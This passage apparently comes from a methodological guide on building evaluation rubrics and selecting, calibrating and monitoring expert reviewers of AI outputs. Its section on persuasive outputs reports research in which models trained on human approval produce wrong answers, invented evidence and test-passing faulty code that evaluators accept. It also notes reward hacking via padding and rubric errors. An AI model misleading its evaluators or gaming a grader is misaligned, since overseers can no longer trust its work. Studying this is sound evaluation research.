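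Zheng and colleagues combined common criteria with case-specific ones. The common criteria, on matters such as safety and communication, make up a larger share of the rubric for simpler cases than for complex ones. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. A law firm that reviews many similar memos could take the same approach by keeping a permanent set of criteria and adding a few for each agreement, such as one about the provision in the annex.

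### Trees and gates

In a flat rubric with equal weights, the subject with the most criteria has the most influence on the score. Suppose ten criteria test whether the memo finds the relevant provisions and two test its advice. A memo that finds every provision but gives no useful advice scores 10 out of 12, or 83%, even if the client cares just as much about the advice.

A hierarchical rubric avoids this by fixing the weight of each subject before dividing it. If provisions and advice are two branches of equal weight, the same memo scores 50%, however many criteria each branch contains. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such trees to judge whether AI systems could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Each tree starts with a broad outcome, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and divides it into ever narrower requirements, down to "leaves" that a grader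 marks as pass or fail. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

The team kept dividing each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. They wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, which took several weeks per paper. The finished rubrics had 8,316 leaves (requirements not divided further), or about 416 per paper. Even at five minutes per leaf, grading one attempt at one paper would take about 35 hours, and in practice manual grading took tens of hours. This much detail makes sense when a rubric will be used for many attempts at the same task, but it is far too much for a single memo.

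Trees also let graders give credit for partial progress. Some leaves in *PaperBench* test whether the code looks right, some whether it ran and some whether the results match the paper. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, graders mark only the leaves about code. Scores for OpenAI's o1 on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so credit for the early steps only weakly predicted overall success.

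Some faults should not be open to averaging at all. Maloo gives each task five mandatory criteria, five for depth and five for excellence. An output that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. If it passes them all, its score is

0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

where *g* is the share of depth criteria that it meets and *i* the share of excellence criteria. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, got through this gate on only 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the depth criteria, so an ordinary average would have given it substantial credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

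The drawback of a gate is that one marking error can fail a good output. If a reviewer correctly recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, an output that meets all five has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of passing. Nearly a quarter of outputs that deserved to pass would score zero. Gates suit accept-or-reject decisions, where the reviewer can look again at each failure. They are less precise for ranking, since every output that fails gets the same score. In *KWBench*, no model passed the gate on 107 of the 223 tasks, so those tasks did not help to rank the models.

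### Trying the rubric on known outputs

Before testing a rubric, its author should give it to a second expert. *Xpertbench* requires at least one other expert in the field to check each criterion's facts, clarity and weight, and to confirm that it tests only one thing. The rubric's author then revises it until the reviewer has no objections, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks. The second expert should also mark one or two outputs using only the written rubric, because rubric authors tend to read their own wording as they meant it.

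The next step is to test the rubric on outputs whose quality the organiser already knows. Maloo uses imagined answers. A good one should meet all five mandatory criteria and three or four of the five for depth, while a superficial one should fail one or two mandatory criteria. If the superficial answer passes them all, the rubric is too easy. Imagining answers takes almost no effort, but they will contain only the faults that the author has already thought of.

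Tkachenko and colleagues use real answers, some from a strong model and some from a weak one. For each criterion they calculate an "edge", the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do. Here is how five good and five weak memos might come out:

| Criterion | Good memos that meet it | Weak memos that meet it | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the provision in the annex | 4 | 1 | +0.6 |
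| Names the parties | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Estimates the cost of losing the customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarises every clause of the agreement | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |

The criterion about the annex works as intended. The one about summarising every clause seems to reward padding, and the author should probably delete it. Tkachenko and colleagues remove any criterion with an edge below −0.10, but they use only five strong answers and three weak ones per task, so a single answer can push a criterion below that limit. The method also assumes that the strong model is better in every respect. If the strong model made overconfident claims more often than the weak one, a useful criterion against overconfidence would have a negative edge and be removed. An expert should therefore review each criterion before it is removed.

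Whether to keep a criterion that every output meets depends on what the review is for. If the review ranks outputs, the criterion only takes up reviewers' time. In Yang and colleagues' legal experiment, about three-quarters of criterion-level comparisons were ties. If the review decides whether a memo may go to the client, a criterion such as "names the correct parties" should stay, because any memo that does fail it must not go out. A criterion that no output meets may become useful as models improve, or it may require something that no professional would do.

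Scoring good human work helps tell these apart. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and a separate group mark the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Most physicians in the available pool were residents, who are still in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise found that the human-written responses in HealthBench did not score highly under its own rubrics. Doctors who write briefly leave out much of what they know, so a low score may mean the rubric lists everything an answer could include instead of what the patient needs. Zheng and colleagues responded by giving credit only to answers that meet at least ten criteria, roughly the physicians' average. This threshold is realistic, but it doesn't show which ten criteria matter.

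Missing criteria are harder to find because the scores don't reveal them. One way to find them is to ask an expert who has not seen the rubric what is wrong with the highest-scoring output. Tkachenko and colleagues automate this by having a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion, asking another model what the answer lacks, and turning the relevant gaps into new criteria. They do the same with deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch.

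A halo effect makes marks on unrelated criteria rise and fall together. If every well-written memo also gets credit for the correct deadline, someone should check whether those deadlines are correct. In *KWBench*, the automated grader receives one criterion at a time, so success on one cannot make up for failure on another. Human reviewers can get part of this benefit by marking one criterion across all the memos before moving to the next, though they have to open each memo several times.

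Reviewers' standards can also shift as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift": people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their view of what the criteria should be. A lawyer may not think of penalising invented clause numbers until she finds one in the sixth memo, after marking five without checking for them.

In Abdoli and colleagues' rubric, experts write the positive criteria before seeing any model's answer and keep them fixed, then add penalties for the errors each answer contains. This catches faults that nobody predicted, but it makes scores harder to compare, since an expert who reads one answer more closely will find more to penalise. It is safer to look for new faults in a trial batch, add them to the rubric, and then apply the same version to every output. If a criterion has to change later, reviewers should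 mark the earlier outputs again. Re-marking a few of the first outputs at the end will show whether reviewers have started applying the same rubric more strictly or leniently.

### Drafting with AI and correcting by hand

By 2026, developers of large benchmarks commonly had AI models write the first draft of a rubric. For *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then rewrote them. For *KWBench*, at least three models each drafted a full rubric from the expert notes, to keep any one model's blind spots out of the final version, and Maloo selected the best criteria himself. Practitioners had checked that the scenarios and expert reasoning were realistic, but that check did not cover the final rubric.

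Neither project compared its rubrics with ones that experts wrote unaided. The best available evidence comes from *Rubricon*, in which GPT-5.1 drafted and revised rubrics without human editing. Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank answers from eight models and compared the ranking with the one from an expert-written rubric. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.359 for a first draft, 0.408 after one round of revision and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393.

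Adding criteria from spare drafts and from a closer reading of the request made almost no difference. The revision step with the largest gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, was writing bad answers and adding criteria for their faults. People who write rubrics by hand could do the same.

A correlation of 0.428 is far from 1, so an AI-written rubric will often rank answers differently from an expert's. Some of the gap may come from flaws in the expert-written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the experts' criteria were vague and inconsistent about numerical precision. It is hard to judge how good 0.428 is without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. The researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. They expect this to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch, but they tested neither the time saved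 nor the quality of the corrected rubrics.

The main risk in correcting a draft rubric is that experts will improve the criteria in front of them and overlook the ones that are missing. Before opening the draft, an expert can guard against this by listing the five or so things that would make her reject an output. She will then notice if the draft lacks one of them.

### Training a model against a rubric

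To train a model on rubric scores, developers have it write several answers to the same question. An automated grader scores each answer against the rubric, and the training method makes answers that score above the group's average more likely in future. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't affect this training. If it is worth 5 points out of 20, it adds 0.25 to each score and 0.25 to the average, so the difference between each score and the average stays the same.

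Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in this way on 1,204 HealthBench questions, using their AI-written rubrics. They tested it on 500 other questions with the physicians' rubrics. The model scored 20.5% higher than before training and 4.5% higher than the same model trained on rubrics from the best competing method. The 4.5% difference was about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it persisted when two other AI models did the grading.

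Since the test used new questions and criteria written by other people, the model had learned more than how to satisfy particular items in its training rubrics. The result is still a rubric score, so it doesn't capture changes that neither set of rubrics covers, such as answers becoming tiresome to read. Maloo believes that models already use length to make up for a lack of insight, and get credit for data and formatting while missing the main problem. A rubric that rewards content but never penalizes padding would encourage this.

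Training also depends most on how a rubric scores the best answers, which is the part its writers are least likely to have tested. As the model improves, more of its answers score near the top, where small errors in the rubric determine which answers it learns from. Abdoli and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who found that training on an imperfect score goes wrong mainly because of errors among high-scoring answers. Criteria for training therefore need to separate excellent answers from good ones, and rubric writers need to keep testing the criteria on the newest outputs. Developers should also have experts compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If the score keeps rising but the experts stop preferring the newer answers, the model is learning from errors in the rubric.

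## Choosing reviewers: what expertise adds and where it runs out

A good rubric helps a junior lawyer check that the change-of-control memo gives the right deadline, but it does not help her notice a provision in the annex that the rubric's author missed. A more experienced lawyer might look in the annex without prompting, though a candidate's CV shows only some kinds of experience.

### Kinds of expertise and how to test for them

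A reviewer may need to know the subject, have practice in the particular task, be good at assessing other people's work, and know how AI systems tend to go wrong. People often have some of these abilities without the others. A professor of contract law may never have read an agreement for the sale of a company, and a lawyer who reads them every week may be poor at explaining what is wrong with a colleague's draft.

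| Ability | What it adds to a review of the memo | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Spots a misstatement of the law | Qualifications, and questions on the exact topic |
| Practice in the task | Knows that such provisions often sit in annexes | Recent examples of similar work |
| Skill in assessing others' work | Separates a serious omission from a matter of style | A written review of a trial output |
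| Knowledge of AI errors | Opens the agreement to check that clause 14.2 exists | Trial outputs with invented sources |

Credentials are easy to check, but they mostly show that a reviewer knows the subject. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues recruited ten registered dietitians with an average of 9.6 years' experience and ten clinical psychologists with an average of 15.2 for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). Only three of the dietitians and none of the psychologists had used AI tools in their work.

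A trial set can test all these abilities together. The organiser collects perhaps ten outputs, some sound and the rest containing 20 known faults in total, and gives candidates the same time they would have on the job. She then counts the faults each candidate finds and the sound passages each one wrongly criticises. Without the sound passages, a candidate who objected to every paragraph would get full marks.

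A set of 20 faults can rule out weak candidates but cannot rank good ones. If a reviewer finds 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so someone who finds 12 may be just as good. The set should include different kinds of fault, such as a wrong deadline, an omitted provision and an invented clause number. When the organiser is choosing a team, it matters which faults each person misses, because a second reviewer who misses the same faults as the first adds little.

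### Translators against crowd workers

Machine translation offers an unusually clean comparison of experts and non-experts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition in which research teams enter their translation systems. Each language pair had 1,400 to 2,000 segments of text and ten sets of translations, including two or three by people.

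Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, scored each segment from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair scored the same segments on the same scale. A separate group of six professionals marked individual errors, with a weight of 5 for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Because the crowd workers and the first group of professionals used the same scale, comparing their scores shows the effect of expertise separately from the effect of changing the method.

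| | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English–German: best and worst average score | 5.31 and 4.85 | 5.16 and 3.32 |
| English–German: ranks of the three human translations | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Chinese–English: best and worst average score | 5.11 and 4.83 | 4.34 and 3.89 |
| Chinese–English: ranks of the two human translations | 2, 7 | 1, 2 |

The crowd workers gave nearly everything about five out of six. In English to German, the professionals' scores covered a range four times as wide. One human translation in that set was deliberately free, reworded by linguists as much as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

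For some purposes, the crowd workers did as well as the professionals. In both language pairs, the two groups put the same two systems in the last two places. In English to German, the published averages give a rank correlation of 0.94 between the groups, so a developer who only wanted to drop the weakest systems could have saved the translators' fees. In Chinese to English the correlation is about 0.33, but this overstates the disagreement. The professionals scored all eight machine systems within 0.14 points of one another, so their order means little. The crowd workers' serious mistake was to rank a human translation seventh when the professionals rated it clearly better than the machines.

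One weakness of the comparison is that the professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd workers only once, though having fewer ratings would make the crowd's averages noisier and wouldn't pull them closer together. Another is that there was no answer key, so experts in effect set the standard for judging experts. It is somewhat reassuring that two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, ranked the systems in much the same order.

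Non-experts may also become less adequate reviewers as AI systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers used older translation systems, and that their findings may not hold for better ones. Almost anyone can spot gross errors, but once a system stops making them, only subtler ones remain. An organiser who relies on non-experts should therefore retest them after each major change of model.

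### Experts and lay readers on health advice

Szymanski and colleagues had dietitians and psychologists compare answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, to 25 questions in each field. Ten lay readers per field, recruited online, chose between the same answers. The study compared both groups' choices with those of a third judge, the AI model GPT-4. Lay readers agreed with it 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. The experts agreed with one another more often than with GPT-4, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

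These figures show that experts and lay readers had different preferences, but not how different. If each percentage is based on one pooled verdict per question, the dietitians and lay readers could have agreed on anywhere from 44% to 84% of the questions.

The experts' written reasons are more informative. One dietitian objected that an answer wrongly blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Another psychologist preferred a short answer because a long list of symptoms might distress a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A lay reader could easily find the longer answer more helpful. But Szymanski and colleagues did not analyse lay readers' reasons, so this explanation of the gap between experts and lay readers is a guess.

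*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, compared how three communication experts, crowd workers and AI models rated 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. People wrote the replies, so the study tested how well reviewers judge support, not how well they spot AI errors. The experts were more consistent than the crowd workers, with a median agreement of 0.58 across 21 questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

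The experts' agreement depended heavily on what they were judging. It reached 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether it explored the other person's feelings, both of which a reviewer can see in the text. It was only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings. Expert reviewers therefore still need clear criteria.

Clinicians had a similar difficulty in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (2026), by Jha, Jain and colleagues. Three medical professionals rated 59 of the chatbot's answers to questions from pregnant women in India. On the same kind of scale, their agreement was 0.45 for medical correctness but 0.14 for the quality of communication. Medical training does not seem to give clinicians a common standard for tone and clarity. It makes sense to have clinicians check that an answer is correct and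 to ask some patients whether they can follow it.

None of these studies compares experts with non-experts on legal memos, code or scientific papers. The same pattern may well hold, since recognising errors in such work also takes specialist knowledge. But an organiser should confirm it with a trial set before paying for scarce experts.

### Where expertise runs out

An expert outside her specialty can be confidently wrong. Jha and colleagues saw this problem in an early version of their automated grader, which agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked India-specific guidance as incorrect. An obstetrician trained in another country might do the same. She might also not know the team's rule for India that the chatbot must never speculate about the sex of a fetus. The team improved the grader by giving it the relevant guidelines and instructing it to check each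 claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. Human reviewers working at the edge of their specialty would probably benefit from the same instruction.

Seniority does not guarantee a careful review. Senior people are expensive and busy, which tempts them to skim. An organiser can test for skimming by planting a fault near the end of a long trial output, and can discourage it by agreeing a minimum reading time before the work starts.

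Conflicts of interest can be hard to avoid in narrow fields. Members of the hospital and the non-profit that helped plan the Indian chatbot also rated its answers. They knew the local patients and guidelines, but they also had a stake in the project. A reviewer who expects an AI system to take her work has the opposite incentive, to be too harsh. Hiding which system produced each output helps when the review compares several systems. When there is only one, the organiser can ask an outsider to review a sample of the same outputs.

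Some reviewers will paste the task into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. The organiser then pays an expert's rate for an automated grader, and may not notice because the verdicts will look consistent. In Kumar and colleagues' study, three AI models agreed with one another slightly more than the three experts did (medians of 0.60 and 0.55 on the same measure). Three reviewers who all consulted chatbots could therefore agree well while sharing the chatbots' errors.

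Szymanski and colleagues' figures provide a rough check for whether a reviewer is relying on a chatbot. Their dietitians agreed with GPT-4 only 64% of the time, so a dietitian who matched a chatbot on 90% of similar questions would deserve a closer look. High agreement would not prove that the dietitian had used the chatbot, because lay readers matched GPT-4 80% of the time, presumably without asking it. Written reasons are better evidence. The experts' reasons drew on knowledge from outside the text, while the AI judge's mostly repeated details from the question or the answer. An organiser can therefore ask reviewers to name the clause or guideline behind each criticism.

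Naveed and Fain (2026) stopped participants from pasting text into the draft box in their study of AI-assisted writing, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. This makes copying slower, but anyone can retype a chatbot's answer. A complete ban on reviewers using chatbots is hard to enforce and may be unnecessary, since looking up an unfamiliar term does little harm. It is more practical to require reviewers to reach their own verdict first, disclose any use of AI and keep confidential documents out of outside tools.

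### Outputs that persuade without being right

A qualified and honest reviewer can still approve a wrong output because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes this more likely in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

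In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to answer a question about a long passage. They saw two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and all had experience with close reading. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong outputs.

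| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted approval on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the first kind of training, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The programmers spent slightly longer on the newer outputs, so lack of effort does not explain the change.

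Before training, the model would sometimes start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed its mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The faulty programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In a pilot study, people had typically tried only two or three simple tests, and the researchers modelled the training reward on this habit. A trial set for reviewers should therefore use outputs from the current model, because catching an older model's contradictions is weak evidence that a reviewer can catch a newer model's errors.

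Later work cast doubt on the training part of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward model for the question task never saw the passage, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to answer roughly 86–88% of the questions, but it could still earn rewards by sounding right.

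Chandna and colleagues reran the training that used general preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two kinds of training. They accept that rewarding approval can teach a model to mislead people.

The criticism is a convincing reason not to use Wen and colleagues' figures to estimate how much ordinary training increases the danger. The human results still matter for choosing reviewers, because people approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The evaluators also had only three minutes, too little time for most people to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different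 ability, so it remains unclear how much better specialists with more time would do.

Users' approval of an AI model can diverge widely from its accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured how accurately a model answered factual questions when a user kept arguing for another answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 59.6% without such instructions. In separate studies with about 400 people, users rated the more accurate version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. These were ordinary users discussing policy or getting feedback on emails, and nobody had asked them to check facts, so their ratings don't show how well a careful reviewer would do.

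A sensible precaution is for reviewers to do part of the task before they read the output. A lawyer could list the provisions in the services agreement that a change of control would trigger, then compare her list with the memo. This takes longer, but the memo cannot influence a list she has already made. None of these studies tested the precaution, so an organiser should try it on a trial set first.

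### One specialist or three generalists

Suppose an organiser has $900 to spend on finding serious faults in the memo. She can hire one specialist in company sales for three hours at $300 an hour, or three general commercial lawyers for three hours each at $100 an hour. In a trial, the specialist found 80% of serious faults and each generalist found 50%. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the calculation treats them as exact.

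If the three generalists each miss half the faults, independently of one another, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Together they would find 87.5% of the faults, more than the specialist would.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the generalists may share a blind spot. Perhaps none of them knows that a particular licence lapses when a company changes hands. Let *h* be the share of serious faults that no generalist can see. Since each generalist still finds 50% of all faults, each must find 0.5/(1 − *h*) of the visible ones. If they search for those independently, the share of all faults that they find together is

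(1 − *h*) × [1 − (1 − 0.5/(1 − *h*))³]

| Faults no generalist can see (*h*) | Found by three generalists | Found by one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 30% | 68% | 80% |

The specialist becomes the better choice once *h* exceeds about 13.5%. The organiser cannot tell whether it does from the generalists' individual scores, because each generalist finds 50% of the faults in every row. She has to count how many of the 20 faults in the trial set all three missed. She should expect two or three if their misses are independent and about six if *h* is 30%. If their misses are independent, six or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The test works only if the trial set includes faults that take specialist knowledge to find.

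The generalists' advantage also depends on following up every objection, including those only one of them raises. If the organiser acts only on faults that at least two of the three report, independent generalists catch 50% of the faults, no better than one working alone. Following up every objection means investigating three people's false alarms, and the $900 does not cover that work.

Splitting the money may be better than either option. If *h* is 30%, two generalists would find 92% of the visible faults for $600, and the remaining $300 would buy an hour with the specialist. If she spent that hour only on the passages that need her knowledge and found 80% of the faults there, the team would find 88% of all serious faults (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.8). But the organiser would have to know which passages to send her, and the team would still miss a provision in an annex that nobody thought to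 include.

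## Aligning reviewers and checking them with known items

Good reviewers can still apply the same rubric differently. If a criterion requires the memo to recommend asking the customer for a waiver, one lawyer may insist on a clear recommendation while another gives credit for a passing mention. Reviewers can discover such differences in a calibration session, where they practise together before the review on outputs that don't count. During the review, the organiser can check reviewers with control items, which are outputs of known quality placed unlabelled among the others.

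### A calibration session, step by step

Suppose four lawyers are about to review 100 change-of-control memos. The organiser chooses ten other memos of mixed quality for practice and sets five of them aside.

1. Each lawyer reads the rubric alone and notes anything unclear.
2. Each marks the first five memos without talking to the others.
3. The organiser puts the marks side by side and finds the criteria with the widest gaps.
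4. The lawyers explain those marks, pointing to the passage that decided each one.
5. The organiser adds the agreed reading to the rubric, with an example from the memos.
6. The lawyers mark the five fresh memos, again alone. If wide gaps remain, they discuss them and try another fresh set.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large AI models, describes a similar workflow for expert reviewers and attributes its value to the order of the steps. If lawyers talk before they mark, their marks can't show how each of them read the rubric. The paper also recommends checking the draft instructions against a checklist before any expert sees them, because using experts to find gaps is expensive.

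Starting with the items raters disagree on most keeps the session short. In *When less is more*, a study of a scale for rating teamwork among health students, raters scored a practice video a week ahead and then met for an hour. The trainers collected independent ratings first and spent the discussion on the items where those ratings differed most. Definitions alone may not be enough, so examples are worth including. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog raters, found that a written list of benchmarks did not help some of the raters. It suggests letting raters see and discuss examples of each level, a method called frame-of-reference training.

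The final step needs fresh memos because the lawyers will remember the marks they agreed for the first five.

### What a session can fix, and its main risk

Calibration helps most when reviewers have misread the instructions. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, annotators sometimes misread "no regression", a label for a model's responses. It meant that the model's original answer was already correct, but they took it to mean that the model's performance had not got worse. Renaming the label "already correct" removed the ambiguity.

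Training can also align reviewers who use a scale differently. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or skip an 11-minute video explaining a scale for grant proposals, from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The professors then chose scores for four short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, which should get a 5. Those who watched the video chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Experience made no measurable difference, although the experienced reviewers had served on an average of 19 panels. Sattler and colleagues suggest that academics, who are used to treating 50% as a fail, may carry that habit over to a scale whose midpoint means "good".

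The descriptions came word for word from the scale's official definitions, and nobody scored a real proposal. The experiment therefore shows that a short video can teach people what the numbers mean. It did not test the harder task of judging whether a weakness is moderate or major.

There is less evidence from AI review. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two people sorted cases of AI failure by how well a technical method explained them. On coding tasks, they agreed on 47.4% of 19 cases before a calibration discussion and 88.2% of 34 cases afterwards. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but there was no comparison group that practised without a discussion.

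Training has less effect when reviewers already agree. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial where a training video did not improve reliability among eight surgeons judging a simple knot. The untrained surgeons' reliability was already 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By contrast, *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 as raters learned to use a new form for assessing doctors' teaching.

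The main risk is that reviewers learn to conform. If the most senior lawyer wrongly believes that a passing mention of the waiver is enough, the other three may adopt her view, and all four will then mark the fresh memos the same way. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers without making the final scores more reliable. Having the senior lawyer speak last helps prevent this.

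A better safeguard is a standard from outside the group. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded AI responses independently before and after a calibration workshop. The researchers compared both rounds with the coding of three experts to see whether the annotators were moving towards the experts or only towards one another. Some differences will remain after any session because they reflect real professional disagreement, and one group of psychiatrists still disagreed after 90 minutes of calibration.

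### Running the live review

Reviewers should not know where an output came from, because the label alone can change their verdict. In *Human or machine?*, translations labelled as AI work received an average of 12.35 out of 15, and those labelled as human work received 13.67. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested the effect on judgements of literary style. People chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped them. The effect can be small. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions lower when the label named ChatGPT, but they rated nearly all the questions highly.

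Removing the label does not always hide the source, as OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work showed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three evaluators compared answers about drug treatment from ChatGPT and physicians, and could reliably tell which were which. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical AI, therefore asks researchers to report whether their blinding worked. One practical check comes from *Can AI Write MCQs?*, which put all the exam questions into one template, had participants rate them, and only then asked who had written each one.

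If there are two possible sources and reviewers guess the right one about half the time, the blinding has worked. If they do much better, the organiser can check whether they scored AI outputs lower when they recognised them as AI. That comparison needs care, because a reviewer who thinks the work is poor may guess "AI" for that reason.

Each reviewer should get the outputs in a different random order. *Can AI Write MCQs?* used one random order for everyone, which keeps the conditions equal but means the same questions always come last. If those questions get low scores, it may be because they are worse or because the raters are tired. The review software should keep each reviewer's first, independent verdict even if she later changes her mind.

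The organiser can use the time spent on the practice memos to set a daily limit on reviews, since there is no obvious limit on how many an expert can do well. If careful reading took 20 minutes per memo, 12 memos fill four hours, and a lawyer who returns 30 in that time is probably skimming. Short review times are a useful warning, but a slow reviewer may be distracted rather than careful.

Reviewers' standards can drift over a longer review. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing trainee doctors, notes that recently seen cases often influence assessors' criteria. For example, a lawyer who has just read ten bad memos may rate a mediocre one too highly. Regular practice can limit this drift. In *Exposía* (2026), the team grading students' research proposals held weekly calibration sessions, where they graded samples together and then discussed difficult cases.

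Having lawyers re-mark early memos can reveal drift, especially if they don't know which memos are repeats, but a handful of repeats is rarely enough. If a lawyer's scores on the same memo typically vary by about one point at random, the average change over five repeated memos has a standard error of about 0.63 points, so an average fall of one point could easily be chance. With ten memos the standard error is about 0.45, and the same fall would be fairly good evidence that she has become stricter.

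The repeated memos should include flawed ones, because repeating only excellent memos would make the reviewers look more consistent than they are. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, experienced reviewers scored proposals twice, two weeks apart. They were fairly consistent when a proposal had no weaknesses and less so when it had some.

### Control items in METR's study of code review

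METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the clearest example of control items in March 2026. METR (2026) examined whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests would also satisfy maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a program. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source programs. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and, as controls, 47 changes written by people that the projects had adopted. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people but were not told which.

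The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. But on average they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections were probably requests for a little more work.

If maintainers turn down nearly a third of work that was good enough to adopt, their raw acceptance rate will understate how much of the AI's work is good enough. METR therefore divides each model's rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

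METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 control items and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Even if the 34% were exact, the adjusted score of 50% could be as low as 42% (34/81) or as high as 62% (34/55). Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many control items.

The main result, that the maintainers were stricter than the tests, holds up better and is clear, though the size of the difference is less certain. Without the adjustment, the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average raw acceptance rate of about 23%. Dividing that 23% by 55% instead of 68% shrinks the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and dividing it by 81% widens it to about 30.

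Dividing also rests on assumptions about how the maintainers err. Let *q* be the share of AI changes that deserve to be accepted, *a* the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving change and *f* the chance that she accepts an undeserving one. If maintainers review every change, then

raw acceptance rate = *aq* + *f*(1 − *q*), so *q* = (raw rate − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

METR's method sets *a* to 68% and *f* to zero, so a raw rate of 34% gives a *q* of 50%. If maintainers also accept 10% of undeserving changes, *q* is 41%. If they accept no undeserving changes but only 60% of deserving AI changes, because they are harder on AI work than on human work, *q* is 57%.

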